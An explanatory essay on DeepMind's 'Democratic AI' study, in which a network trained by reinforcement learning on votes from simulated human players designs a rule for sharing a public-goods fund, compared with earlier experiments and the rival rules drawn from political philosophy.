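# Democratic AI: training a machine to design redistribution rules that people vote for

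## What the study set out to do

Democratic AI is a method for training a neural network to design a rule that people will prefer in a vote. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 4 July 2022. Their January preprint has the American spelling *Human-centered* in its title and a few slightly different figures. Ten of the eleven authors worked at the London AI laboratory DeepMind, two of whom also held posts at University College London and the University of Oxford. The eleventh, the economist Oliver Hauser, was at the University of Exeter.

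The team tested the method on one problem: how to divide the proceeds after four people put money into a common investment and it grows. This question reliably divides political opinion. In votes by people playing for real money, the network's rule won a majority against every rival rule in the study.

### Rules for self-interested people

Game theorists usually take the rules of a situation as given and work out how people will behave under them. Economists who practise mechanism design instead start from an outcome they want and look for rules under which self-interested people will produce it.

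*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a later review by several members of the same team, explains the idea with a sealed-bid auction. If the highest bidder pays what he bid, every buyer has a reason to bid less than the object is worth to him. If the highest bidder instead pays the second-highest bid, even a selfish buyer has no reason to bid dishonestly. A buyer who values a painting at £100, for example, can do no better than to bid £100. A lower bid would not reduce the price he pays if he wins, and he might miss the chance to buy the painting for less than £100. A higher bid would make a difference only if a rival had bid more than £100, and he would then pay more than the painting is worth to him.

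Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the 2007 economics prize for laying the foundations of mechanism design theory. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), the theory has helped economists identify efficient trading mechanisms, regulation schemes and voting procedures. Much of the difficulty comes from people using private information for their own ends. The Nobel Prize Committee's *Leonid Hurwicz, Eric S. Maskin and Roger B. Myerson* (2007) gives the example of people who misreport this information to pay less towards a shared project.

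Shared projects can set individual interests against the group's even when nobody can lie. Rockenbach and Wolff (2016), in *Designing Institutions for Social Dilemmas*, used a standard laboratory version of this problem. Four players each hold 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally, so a player gets back only 0.4 tokens for each one contributed. If all four give everything, each ends with 32. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the three end with 24 each and the fourth with 44. If nobody gives anything, each stays at 20. Whatever the others do, each player is better off keeping the tokens, but if they all do so, they end with less than if they had all contributed.

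This is the public goods problem, and the player who ends up with 44 is a free rider. When people play such a game repeatedly, they tend to contribute something at first and less in later rounds.

Koster and colleagues kept the four players and the factor of 1.6, but they let players start with unequal amounts of money and let the fund be divided in many ways, not just equally. Choosing how to divide the fund is a problem in mechanism design, because the division affects players' reasons for paying into it. Paying people according to what they put in gives them less reason to free ride, though it may leave those who started with little far behind. Taking heavily from the richest player may lead that player to stop contributing, which leaves less for everyone. Koster and colleagues say that any of these problems could make a rule unpopular, and it isn't obvious which compromise among them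 people would choose.

### Training by score

Reinforcement learning trains a program using a score. The program has a policy, a procedure that turns what it observes into an action. After each action, the program receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy slightly to raise the score. After enough repetitions, the policy can become very good at whatever the score measures. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. In the DeepMind study, the policy observes how many coins each player received and contributed in the current round, then divides the common fund among the four players.

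A neural network can help because economists often can't derive good rules with pencil and paper. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that theorists solved the revenue-maximising auction for a single item more than 40 years ago, but have only partly solved the case of two bidders and two items. Researchers can also test rules in a simulated economy of artificial agents, but they usually have to decide by hand what form the rule may take, so the search stays "constrained by the imagination of the researcher". A neural network can represent a far wider range of rules, though it is usually hard to tell what rule it has learned.

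The second drawback, which is more important here, is that somebody has to choose the score. The review describes an earlier system, the AI Economist, whose developers trained a network to set income tax brackets in a simulated world where artificial agents gathered wood and stone and built houses. Its score was productivity multiplied by equality. That is a reasonable goal, but a person who cares mostly about growth, or mostly about the poorest, would have chosen a different formula and probably got a different tax schedule.

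### Votes in place of a formula

Value alignment is the problem of building AI systems that behave in ways people prefer. Part of the problem is technical, since a network may learn something other than what its makers intended. Koster and colleagues focus on people's disagreement about what is good, which would remain even if the engineering were perfect. They note that economists and political scientists often disagree about which arrangements make a society fair or efficient. If AI researchers write their own idea of fairness into the score, the system will reflect the preferences of a group that may not resemble the wider population.

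The team proposed to leave out the formula and train the network to win votes. In a July 2022 University of Exeter press release, *‘Democratic AI’ makes more favoured economic policy decisions*, Hauser described the aim as "maximising the majority preferences of a group of people". The network receives no definition of fairness, equality or efficiency. If voters care about those things, rules that provide them should win more votes, and training will push the network towards such rules. The team presents this as extending earlier participatory work, including the 2017 research by Paul Christiano and colleagues on reinforcement learning from human preferences.

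Using votes spares the researchers from deciding how much equality is worth how much growth. They still decide who votes, what the voters have experienced beforehand, which alternative stands against the network's rule, and that each vote counts the same. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the point about alternatives in the preprint's supplement and treat it as an advantage, a way for people to keep control of the process. But an election result depends on who else is standing, so the choice of rivals also influences what the network learns. Koster and colleagues also insist that they are offering a research method and not a form of AI government.

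### The loop

The method runs in four steps:

1. The team collects records of people playing the investment game online, in groups of four, under a variety of sharing rules.
2. From these records it trains virtual players, neural networks that imitate how people contribute. A simple formula, which the team based on how people voted in pilot games, determines how the virtual players vote.
3. A further network, the mechanism designer, divides the fund in simulated games. The virtual players respond to its divisions and then vote between its rule and a rival rule. Reinforcement learning adjusts the designer so as to raise its expected number of votes.
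4. The team freezes the finished rule and puts it to new human players, who play ten rounds under it and ten under a rival, and then vote for the one they would rather play again. Their games go back into the stock of records, and the cycle can start over.

The study trains the designer with virtual players because games with people take too long. According to the paper, one training run uses about ten million simulated games, while a single session with human players takes 20 to 30 minutes. The designer never encounters a person during training, so a high score in step 3 shows only that virtual players imitating people vote for the rule, and the evidence about people themselves comes from step 4. The team repeated these steps more than once, and the pilot data used to build the virtual players, from roughly 4,000 participants, include games that people played under earlier versions of the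 network's rule.

The team named its mechanism the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism, or HCRM. Broadly, it pays people according to the share of their own money that they contribute, and it pays very little to those who hold most of it back. It won between 54.5% and about 66% of individual votes against three standard rules drawn from political philosophy. It also beat human referees trained for the same task, with 62.4% of the votes in the journal version and 63.3% in the preprint.

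The human competition was those three rules and 61 referees with about an hour's training, and the closest of the three rules roughly tied with HCRM where starting wealth was most unequal. The Exeter press release's description of the system as "more popular with the players than any human-designed system" is therefore too strong.

### Earlier experiments on choosing rules

Social scientists had been asking people in laboratories to choose rules for decades. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested the philosopher John Rawls's prediction that people who did not know what place they would occupy in society would agree on the principle that does the most for whoever ends up worst off. Groups put in roughly that position did reach agreement, but they overwhelmingly chose the highest possible average income with a floor that nobody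 may fall below. A philosopher's prediction of what people would choose can therefore be wrong, which is some reason to ask them. The DeepMind players, however, knew when they voted whether they were rich or poor in the game, and that this would not change.

In another line of experiments, people choose rules against free riding. Dannenberg and Gallier (2019) survey 38 such experiments in *The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems*. In a well-known 2006 experiment, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let participants move between an ordinary public goods game and one in which players could pay to punish or reward each other. At the start, 37% chose the game with sanctions. By the last of 30 rounds, 93% were in it, contributing 97% of their money.

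Formal votes can show a similar pattern. In a 2018 experiment by Pedro Dal Bó and colleagues, described in the same survey, only 46% of participants voted for a change to the game that would have made cooperation each player's best strategy. But when groups voted again every round, the proportion playing the changed game rose from 55% to 90%. People's first opinion of a rule is evidently a poor predictor of their opinion after experiencing it. This supports the DeepMind procedure, in which people vote only after playing ten rounds under each rule, although ten rounds is not very long.

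In these experiments the researchers had written the options in advance. Rockenbach and Wolff wanted to know what rules people would invent. In 2007 they had 24 economics students at the University of Erfurt spend 70 days, in teams of four, designing and revising rules for the game with the 20 tokens. The students' marks depended heavily on how much the groups playing under their rules earned in total. All the teams began with some form of punishment or redistribution, typically an automatic deduction from whoever had contributed least. By the final round only half still used any, and appeals to the players' better nature had become more common. The students could invent their own rules, but the experimenters had set total earnings as the goal and forbade them to remove the conflict between individual and group interests. The DeepMind designer had no such restriction and could have adopted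 a rule that gives every player 1.6 times their own contribution, under which players gain nothing by free riding.

The nearest forerunner may be an experiment by Colasante and Russo, *Voting for the distribution rule in a Public Good Game*, which the journal article does not cite. It gave players unequal endowments and let them vote on whether to share the proceeds equally, in proportion to contributions, or progressively according to endowment. Where inequality was greatest, players voted to reduce it. The question was very close to DeepMind's, and the experiment also used real voters and a similar game, but players could choose among only three rules.

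Koster and colleagues mention older experiments in which players voted on contribution thresholds or on whether to exclude people, and they see using AI "to learn a redistribution scheme from scratch" as their own contribution. "From scratch" is a fair description of how the rule was learned, since nobody gave the designer a menu or a formula, and it could settle on practically any division of the fund that depended on the current round's endowments and contributions. The rest of the setup relied on human input. The virtual players were derived from thousands of people's games, and in training the designer had to win more votes than a rule that people had written.

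## Setting up the game and the rival rules

### One round of the game

Four people play the investment game together online. At the start of each round, every player receives some coins, called the endowment. One player, chosen at random, is the head player and always receives 10 coins. The other three, the tail players, all receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. Endowments stay the same for the whole session. Koster and colleagues write a group's endowments as (10, 4, 4, 4), for example. In a (10, 10, 10, 10) group, everyone starts equal and the head player has no advantage. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same amount. It is 0.38 in the most unequal groups, (10, 2, 2, 2), a level the team compares to present-day Russia's.

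Each player privately splits the endowment between a common project and a private account. Coins in the private account stay as they are, while those in the project grow by a factor of 1.6. A sharing rule, known to players as the "referee", then divides the resulting fund among the four. The rule can divide the fund in any way, but it can't create or destroy money. A player's payout is what they receive from the fund, and their return is the payout plus the coins they kept. At the end of the round, everyone sees what each player put in and got out. Participants earned up to £8, part of which depended on their returns, and each coin was worth more in groups that had fewer coins.

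If the rule divides the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, and players face the same dilemma as in Rockenbach and Wolff's 20-token game.

Every session began with ten tutorial rounds under equal sharing. In later rounds, players saw a chart of the "original" equal division beside a chart of the division after the referee's changes. This presentation makes equal sharing look natural and any other rule look like interference. Koster and colleagues chose this default partly to show players how the dilemma arises. They also ran control sessions in which players played a block under a different rule after the tutorial. They say the results were almost identical, but they don't report the data.

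### Three rules from political philosophy

In the formulas below, c is a player's contribution, e is that player's endowment, y is the payout, and C is the total that all four players contributed.

The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone the same share of the fund, whatever they put in:

y = 1.6 × C / 4

For this view of justice, Koster and colleagues cite the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who defended a radical form of equality.

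The libertarian rule gives each player the proceeds of his or her own coins:

y = 1.6 × c

The fund is then not really shared, because nobody's payout depends on what anyone else does. Each coin contributed returns 1.6 coins, so a player who wants the most money should contribute everything. The team cites Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The match is loose, because Nozick's theory is about how people came to own what they have, and in this game a computer hands out the coins at random.

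The liberal egalitarian rule is based on relative contribution, ρ = c / e, the fraction of the endowment that a player puts in. If P is the sum of the four players' relative contributions, then

y = 1.6 × C × ρ / P

A tail player who gives 2 coins out of 2 gets the same payout as a head player who gives 10 out of 10. The team cites Ronald Dworkin's *Sovereign Virtue* for the underlying idea that people are responsible for what they do but not for the advantages they start with.

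When all four endowments are equal, as in (10, 10, 10, 10) groups, relative contributions are proportional to absolute ones. The liberal egalitarian formula then reduces to y = 1.6 × c, which is the libertarian rule.

Economists were already using this three-way division. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) describe the same three positions, under the same names, as the prominent ones in the debate about how to share what people have produced. They also cite Nielsen and Nozick, but for liberal egalitarianism they cite the economist John Roemer. Koster and colleagues don't cite this experiment, and the shared names may come from philosophy that both teams had read.

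The 2007 experiment gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each (about 50 US dollars) to invest. A random draw determined whether a student's investments doubled or quadrupled. The researchers then paired the students, and each student proposed how to divide what the pair had produced. A strict egalitarian would split the total in half. A libertarian would give each person what their own investment had produced. A liberal egalitarian would divide the total according to how much each person had invested, regardless of the random draw.

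Most students offered their partner less than any of the three ideals required, so the researchers had to use statistics to separate the students' ideas of fairness from their self-interest. They estimated that 43.5% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. These figures are rough because there were so few students, and their standard errors are about 7 to 9 percentage points.

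The students divided the money after they had invested it, so their proposals could not change the total. A student could favour an equal split without risking a collapse in investment in the next round. The DeepMind players, by contrast, spent ten rounds under a rule, and a rule that seems fair when described may be unpleasant to play under.

Luck also affects different things in the two experiments. In Norway it determined the rate of return, while in the DeepMind game everyone's coins grow by the same factor of 1.6 and luck determines the endowment. If the DeepMind team had used Cappelen and colleagues' liberal egalitarian formula unchanged, and divided the fund according to how many coins each player invested, it would have got the libertarian rule. The DeepMind version differs only because it divides each contribution by the player's endowment, which reflects a judgement that players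 are responsible for the fraction they give rather than the number of coins.

Players may well also judge contributions as a fraction of endowment. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, ran two-player games that split the proceeds equally, and fitted a model of how people learn to play them. The model allowed for a dislike of inequality in the coins contributed and in the fraction of endowment contributed. The best-fitting version put all the weight on fractions. In a different type of game, where the group got a fixed reward for reaching a threshold, both seemed to matter.

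### The same round under each rule

In an example group with endowments (10, 4, 4, 4), the head player contributes half, two tail players contribute everything, and the last tail player contributes nothing. The project receives 13 coins, which grow to a fund of 20.8. The relative contributions are 0.5, 1, 1 and 0, so P is 2.5. The table gives each player's payout, with the return in brackets.

| | Head player | First tail player | Second tail player | Third tail player |
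|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Contribution | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Strict egalitarian | 5.2 (10.2) | 5.2 (5.2) | 5.2 (5.2) | 5.2 (9.2) |
| Libertarian | 8 (13) | 6.4 (6.4) | 6.4 (6.4) | 0 (4) |
| Liberal egalitarian | 4.16 (9.16) | 8.32 (8.32) | 8.32 (8.32) | 0 (4) |

The third tail player free rides by keeping his 4 coins, and he gains from this under the strict egalitarian rule. He ends with 9.2 coins, while the other two tail players, who contributed all their coins, end with 5.2 each. If he had contributed his 4 coins, the fund would have grown to 27.2 and he would have ended with 6.8, so he gains 2.4 by keeping them. Under the libertarian rule he loses 2.4, because he ends with 4 coins instead of 6.4. He loses most under the liberal egalitarian rule, where he ends with 4 instead of 7.77.

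A side effect of the liberal egalitarian rule is that the other two tail players are slightly better off if the free rider keeps his 4 coins. Those coins would have added 6.4 to the fund, but he would have drawn 7.77 from it, and the other two players' payouts would have dropped from 8.32 to 7.77 each.

The extra money for the tail players comes from the head player. He puts in 5 coins, which grow to 8, and gets 4.16 back. He ends the round with 9.16 coins, but would have had 10 if he had contributed nothing.

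### When the head player should keep his coins

The head player might hope to do better by contributing everything. Suppose all four players do so under the liberal egalitarian rule. Every relative contribution is then 1, everyone gets a quarter of the fund, and with t standing for a tail player's endowment, the head player's payout is

0.4 × (10 + 3t) = 4 + 1.2t

The player with 10 coins could have kept them, so contributing them leaves him no worse off only if t, the endowment of each other player, is at least 5. In a (10, 4, 4, 4) group he gets back 8.8 coins and loses 1.2, and in a (10, 2, 2, 2) group he gets back 6.4 and loses 3.6. If the other players start with 6 each, he gets back 11.2 and gains 1.2.

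As long as the tail players have less than the head player and give everything, he always does best by giving either everything or nothing. If he gives half in a (10, 4, 4, 4) group, for instance, he ends with 8.89.

His withdrawal hurts the tail players badly. In a (10, 2, 2, 2) group he holds 10 of the 16 coins. If he stops contributing, the fund falls from 25.6 coins to 9.6, and each tail player's payout falls from 6.4 to 3.2. The libertarian rule would keep him contributing, since he gets 16 coins back for his 10. But the tail players would still get 3.2 each, and the original five-to-one gap would remain.

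A better deal than either is possible, but none of the three rules produces it. If everyone in this group contributes everything, a rule could pay the head player slightly more than 10 coins, enough to make contributing worthwhile, and still leave almost 5.2 coins for each tail player.

### Experiment 1: how people contributed

People don't always do what pays best, and they need time to work out what that is. In Experiment 1, Koster and colleagues compared the contributions of 756 players under the three rules. The tail players received 2, 4 or 10 coins. Nobody explained the rules to the players, so they had to learn how each one worked by playing.

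Head players' contributions declined over the ten rounds under the strict egalitarian rule, as contributions usually do in public goods games, and rose under the libertarian rule. Both trends appeared at all three levels of inequality but were modest, with the round number accounting for 1% to 7% of the variation in head players' contributions.

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players quickly learned to contribute more. Although the calculation above gives head players a reason to stop contributing, their contributions did not reliably change in the two unequal conditions. As a result, the fund was smaller than it could have been.

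The team also tested whether head players gave less when the tail players had smaller endowments. They did under the liberal egalitarian rule (P < 0.001), but the tail players' endowments had no significant effect under the strict egalitarian rule (P = 0.745). Under the libertarian rule, the effect was significant in the preprint (P < 0.001) but not in the journal version (P = 0.069).

Both versions conclude that inequality dampened productivity. The journal version's figures support this only for the liberal egalitarian rule, where self-interest is enough to explain it, because the head player's coins earn him less when the tail players are poorer. Under the other two rules, his return doesn't depend on what the tail players have. Each coin earns him 0.4 if the fund is shared equally and 1.6 if everyone gets the proceeds of their own coins. The libertarian result in the preprint would have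 been more surprising, because it would have meant that rich players contribute less when the others are poor, even when this costs them money.

Other experiments have sometimes also found that inequality reduces cooperation under equal sharing. In Wang and colleagues' two-player games with equally productive players, pairs with unequal endowments contributed a smaller fraction of their coins than equal pairs. The richer player gave more coins but a smaller fraction of their endowment. In a ten-round game described in *The Impact of Resource Inequality on Cooperative Behavior in Social Dilemmas* (2025), groups with unequal endowments contributed 55% of their money, compared with 74% for equal groups. But the experimental evidence as a whole is mixed, according to the literature review in *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality* (2023). In the DeepMind data,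 head players under equal sharing gave the same amount regardless of the others' endowments, and tail players gave a larger fraction when they had less.

Experiment 1 has two weaknesses because the team assembled it from a study with another purpose. That study compared an earlier version of the network's rule with the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, and the team left out the games played under the network's rule. First, the strict egalitarian data come from the tutorial rounds, which everyone played first, while still new to the game and with no referee on the screen. Second, the team didn't counterbalance the order of the rules so that practice and fatigue would affect each one equally. Contributions fell under equal sharing and rose later, and practice could explain some of that contrast. Koster and colleagues report a nearly identical pattern in Experiment 2, where they did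 vary the order, and this removes most of the worry.

### Finding the strongest rival

Before testing the network's rule on people, the team wanted to know which rival would be hardest to beat. It built a family of rules around the original three, with two adjustable numbers, v and w, that each run from 0 to 1. Koster and colleagues call this family the "ideological manifold". Let c′ be the average contribution of the other three players, and ρ′ their average relative contribution. Each player's payout is a mixture of an absolute part, A, and a relative part, R:

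A = 1.6 × [w × c + (1 − w) × c′]

R = 1.6 × (C / P) × [w × ρ + (1 − w) × ρ′]

y = v × R + (1 − v) × A

The number w sets how much a player's payout depends on his own contribution versus everyone else's. The number v sets whether contributions count in coins (v = 0) or as fractions of the endowment (v = 1). The factor C / P turns fractions back into coins, so the payouts add up to the fund.

The formula gives the libertarian rule when w = 1 and v = 0, and the liberal egalitarian rule when w = 1 and v = 1. It gives the strict egalitarian rule when w = ¼, for any v, because a player's own contribution then counts as much as each of the other three players' contributions.

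Some rules in the family encourage free riding even more than equal sharing does. When contributions are measured in coins (v = 0), each contributed coin returns 1.6 × w coins to its owner, so a player gains by contributing only if w is above 0.625. If w is also 0, each player's payout comes entirely from what the others contribute, so a contributed coin returns nothing to its owner.

The team then held simulated elections between pairs of rules, with virtual players, the networks that imitate human contributions, as the voters. The preprint gives results for nine rules, with v and w each set to 0, ½ or 1. The liberal egalitarian rule won all eight of its contests:

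| Rival rules | Votes for the liberal egalitarian rule |
|---|---|
| w = 0 (three rules) | 65.3% to 65.7% |
| w = ½ (three rules) | 57.5% to 57.9% |
| w = 1, v = 0 (libertarian) | 53.3% |
| w = 1, v = ½ (halfway between libertarian and liberal egalitarian) | 50.6% |

Koster and colleagues describe the liberal egalitarian rule as the tournament's only Nash equilibrium. If two parties each had to propose one of these rules, and both chose this one, neither could win more votes by switching. The team also found no cycles, in which one rule beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first, so the tournament had a clear winner.

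The virtual voters' choices depended far more on w than on v. They strongly preferred rules that paid players for their own contributions. Whether those contributions counted in coins or as fractions, the question that divides libertarians from liberal egalitarians, changed only about three votes in a hundred at w = 1 and practically none at lower values of w.

Koster and colleagues call the liberal egalitarian rule the strongest competitor in the entire space of mechanisms. Testing nine rules can't establish that, especially when the winner gets 50.6% against its nearest neighbour. A rule with v = ¾, for example, might do just as well. The nine also don't include the strict egalitarian rule, which would almost certainly have lost, because the rules on either side of it, at w = 0 and w = ½, lost by wide margins.

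Given this result, the team used the liberal egalitarian rule as the opponent in training. It also recruited more people for the human vote against this rule than for the votes against the other two, since it expected a closer contest. Choosing the toughest available opponent was sensible because a network that trains against a weak rule can win votes without learning much about what people like. But this approach requires researchers to have a strong rule to begin with. A follow-up paper, *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), cites access to such rules as an example of the strong assumptions behind existing methods of mechanism design.

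In the tournament, the liberal egalitarian rule's vote share ranged from 50.6% to 65.7% depending on its opponent, so a vote share means little unless the rival is named. The same caution applies to the vote shares that the network's rule later won.

The family leaves out several kinds of rule that people might have voted for. None of its rules guarantees a minimum payout, though groups in Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey's experiment overwhelmingly chose an income floor. None bases payouts on endowment itself, as the progressive option in Colasante and Russo's game does. And none denies a payout to free riders who contribute less than a set threshold. Beating the best rule in the family is a real achievement, but a person free to write any rule might have produced a stronger opponent.

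Which rule is strongest also depends on who votes. The study recruited its players in the UK and the US, and a different rule might have been hardest to beat with players from elsewhere. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) studied more than 65,000 people in 60 countries and found that people disagree mainly about whether inequality due to luck is fair. Of the views they studied, the closest to the liberal egalitarian rule is the meritocratic view, which accepts inequality from merit but not from luck. This view is most common in the Western world, and egalitarian and libertarian views have substantial support in many countries.

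## Simulating how people play

Koster and colleagues trained the mechanism designer on the same virtual players that voted in the tournament of rules. They could not have used people, because a training run takes ten million games. At two games per session, that would require about five million sessions and 20 million participants, whereas Experiments 1 to 3 had 4,776 participants in total.

The finished rule can therefore only be as good as the virtual players' imitation of people. In particular, they have to change their contributions as people would when the rule changes.

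### A network that imitates one player

A virtual player is a recurrent neural network, so it carries a memory from one round to the next. After each round it receives 16 numbers: the endowment, contribution, relative contribution and payout of each of the four players. It uses these numbers and its memory to predict what one player will contribute in the next round. Like human players, it doesn't receive the sharing rule.

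The prediction consists of 11 probabilities, one for each contribution from 0 to 10 coins, and the program rules out any amount above the player's endowment. In a simulated game, the program draws each contribution at random according to these probabilities, so two virtual players in the same position may act differently. In the first round of the experiments, most head players contributed nothing, half or all of their 10 coins. If the network predicted only the average, the virtual head players would all contribute a moderate amount instead.

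The team trained the network by imitation learning, in which a program compares the network's probabilities with what players did in recorded games and adjusts the network to reduce a penalty. The main part of the penalty, the cross-entropy, is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the player's actual contribution. It is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. Two smaller terms depend on the size of the network's weights and on how spread out its predictions are. Such terms usually stop a network from fitting the quirks of its data. The network is small, with a layer of 64 units feeding a memory of 16, and training took less than six hours on ordinary processors.

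Imitating players requires no theory of why they contribute. Balaguer and colleagues chose imitation for their follow-up, HCMD-zero, because they didn't want to assume that players were pursuing any particular goal. But without a theory, the network can learn only from past games.

### The pilot games

The training data came from 4,809 pilot games of ten rounds each. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues list the endowments:

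| Endowments | Games |
|---|---|
| Equal | 966 |
| (10, 5, 4, 3) | 1,271 |
| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 326 |
| (10, 8, 5, 3) | 324 |
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 322 |
| (10, 9, 8, 3) | 300 |
| Chosen at random between 1 and 10 | 1,300 |

Only two of the four unequal conditions in the later experiments, (10, 4, 4, 4) and (10, 2, 2, 2), are on this list. They account for 648 games, or about 13%. The wide range of other endowments may still have helped the network learn how endowments generally affect play.

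According to the preprint's supplement, a bot that responded at random had replaced at least one person in 2,318 of the 4,809 games (48%). The methods section mentions only "a handful" of pilot games in which players dropped out. The team didn't train the network to predict the bots' contributions, but the remaining people were still reacting to the bots and may have trusted their group less than they would have trusted a fully human one.

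To check the network, the team collected another 288 games from 384 new players, in the same conditions as the later experiments. The training data had no games in the (10, 6, 6, 6) or (10, 8, 8, 8) conditions, so this partly tested whether the network worked for endowments it hadn't been trained on. The team also used these games to choose the network's size, learning rate and other settings, so the test wasn't fully independent.

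The preprint's evidence that virtual players match people is a set of charts comparing their contributions under each rule and endowment condition. The team points out that the two look similar. The charts are useful for comparing the overall spread of contributions in each round, but a simulation could get this right without getting individual reactions right. For example, the charts don't show whether a virtual player who has just received a low payout does what a person would do next.

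### Predicting play under a rule that does not exist yet

Researchers train virtual players on games under existing rules, but need them to predict how people would play under a new one. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a general paradox of the method. Researchers need a good model of people to find a successful rule, but they can't build that model until people have played under the rule.

Suppose that in all the recorded games, head players who contributed 4 coins got something back. The records would then contain no examples of how these players react to getting nothing. The network would still produce probabilities for this case, as it does for any input, but they would be guesswork.

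Training can make such errors more harmful. If virtual players tolerate treatment that real people would resent, a rule that exploits this will win simulated votes, and training will push the designer towards it. An error that hardly affects the average forecast could therefore greatly affect the finished rule.

Imitation can also miss sudden changes in a whole group, because records from before such a change are a poor guide to behaviour after it. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the telephone, which people adopted much faster once enough others had one.

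The team addressed this by repeating the cycle of collecting games and training. Balaguer and colleagues later measured how much behaviour shifted between cycles. They collected seven sets of games, each under the latest version of their rule, and after each set trained a new model of the players on all the games so far. They then tested every model on every set.

Each model's predictions became progressively worse on later sets. For contributions in the fourth set, the paper reports a relative error of 23.3% for the model trained on the first two sets and 13.8% for the model trained on the first three. These errors are relative to the model trained on all four sets, so they presumably show how much larger the older models' errors were than that model's.

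Changes in behaviour probably explain only part of these gaps. The fourth model had an unfair advantage because it had already trained on the games in the fourth set. The team had also doubled the size of its memory. The two older models make a fairer comparison, since they were the same size and neither had trained on the fourth set. The newer of the two did better, but it had also trained on more groups, 169 instead of 118.

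Balaguer and colleagues also limited how much the designer could change between rounds of data collection. The training program adjusted it 2,000 times in each of the early cycles and 10,000 times in the last. Shorter training keeps the new rule closer to what people have already experienced, but it requires more cycles, each with newly recruited people.

More encouraging evidence comes from a different game. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) studied groups of four who received money from a common pool and decided how much to give back. The researchers trained virtual players on several hundred human games. In all of these games, the allocation rule was some mixture of equal sharing and sharing in proportion to what each player had last returned. The researchers then used the virtual players to train a network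 to allocate the money, and tested that network on 40 new groups of people.

The network's policy, which was not one of the mixtures, adjusted its generosity to the size of the pool and temporarily gave less to players who returned little. Even so, the simulated games closely matched the human ones in total earnings, inequality, the number of players still receiving money and how long the pool lasted. The team judged the match from charts and called the overlap striking. So virtual players can sometimes be used to predict what people will do under an unfamiliar rule, at least for group outcomes.

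### Players who follow their own payoff

Economists often get around the lack of data by assuming that people are selfish, because they can then work out how players would respond to any rule, including one that nobody has played under. Koster and colleagues also used this approach. They built simulated "rational players" and trained a second designer on them, and they call its rule the rational mechanism.

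Each rational player has a number g, which the team calls generosity. It determines the player's contribution c from the endowment e:

c = e / (1 + exp(−g))

When g is 0, the player contributes half the endowment. Each player starts with a random g, which averages 0. After every round, g changes as follows:

new g = g + α × (slope of the player's return with respect to g)

The slope measures how quickly the player's return would rise as g increased if the other three players' contributions stayed the same. If contributing a little more would raise the return, g goes up, and otherwise it goes down. The learning rate α is random and averages 3. The calculation uses the exact sharing rule, which people have to work out from experience.

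A head player who starts by contributing 5 coins under equal sharing would get back 0.4 coins for each extra coin, a loss of 0.6. This player starts at g = 0, where the contribution rises by 2.5 coins per unit of g, so the slope of the player's payoff with respect to g is −1.5. With a learning rate α of 3, g falls to −4.5, and the next contribution is about 0.1 coins. (The preprint's formula omits α, apparently by mistake. Without it, the contribution would fall to 1.8 coins.) Human head players' contributions fell only modestly over ten rounds of equal sharing.

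These "rational" players are not fully rational, because they respond only to the effect of small changes in their contributions. For example, in a (10, 4, 4, 4) group under the liberal egalitarian rule, where the tail players contribute everything, the head player would do best to contribute nothing and keep 10 coins. But if he already contributes more than about 80% of his endowment, each small increase raises his return slightly. The formula then leads him to contribute everything and end with 8.8 coins.

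The rational players voted according to the same human-derived formula as the virtual players. The team says it did this to avoid putting them at an undue disadvantage. The rational mechanism therefore also relied on human data, though only for voting.

### Experiment 3

In Experiment 3, 736 people in 184 groups played ten rounds under HCRM and ten under the rational mechanism, and then voted. HCRM won 421 votes, or 57.2% (P < 0.001). The counts for each condition come from the preprint's supplement:

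| Endowments | Votes for HCRM | Votes for the rational mechanism | HCRM's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 82 | 66 | 55.4% |
| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 74 | 70 | 51.4% |
| (10, 6, 6, 6) | 96 | 48 | 66.7% |
| (10, 8, 8, 8) | 98 | 54 | 64.5% |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 71 | 77 | 48.0% |
| All groups | 421 | 315 | 57.2% |

In unequal groups, the rational mechanism paid mostly the tail players, who made up three of the four voters, and gave little to the head player. The head player soon stopped contributing, which left less money for everyone, including the tail players. Groups earned significantly less under the rational mechanism than under HCRM.

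Koster and colleagues conclude that people don't prefer a rule that serves only the poorer majority, and that human data may be crucial for designing rules. They say that the rational mechanism's policy failed even in the most unequal groups, but the vote there was much closer than this suggests. HCRM won 156 of 292 votes (53.4%) in the two most unequal conditions combined, a lead that could easily be due to chance. The head player holds the largest share of the coins in these groups, so his withdrawal should have done the most damage there. HCRM's clear victories came in the (10, 6, 6, 6) and (10, 8, 8, 8) groups, where it won 194 of 296 votes.

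Training on selfish players produced this rule, which is puzzling because a selfish head player should also stop contributing when he gets little back. The way rational players learn may explain it, though the paper doesn't test this. Suppose a rule pays the head player nothing for contributing 5 coins and 6 coins for contributing 10, with payouts rising evenly in between. A simulated head player who starts at 5 finds that his total rises from 5 coins towards 6 as he contributes more. He ends up contributing nearly everything, even though he could have kept 10 coins by contributing nothing. The designer could exploit this mistake in training, but a person who tried contributing nothing for one round would discover that he earns more that way.

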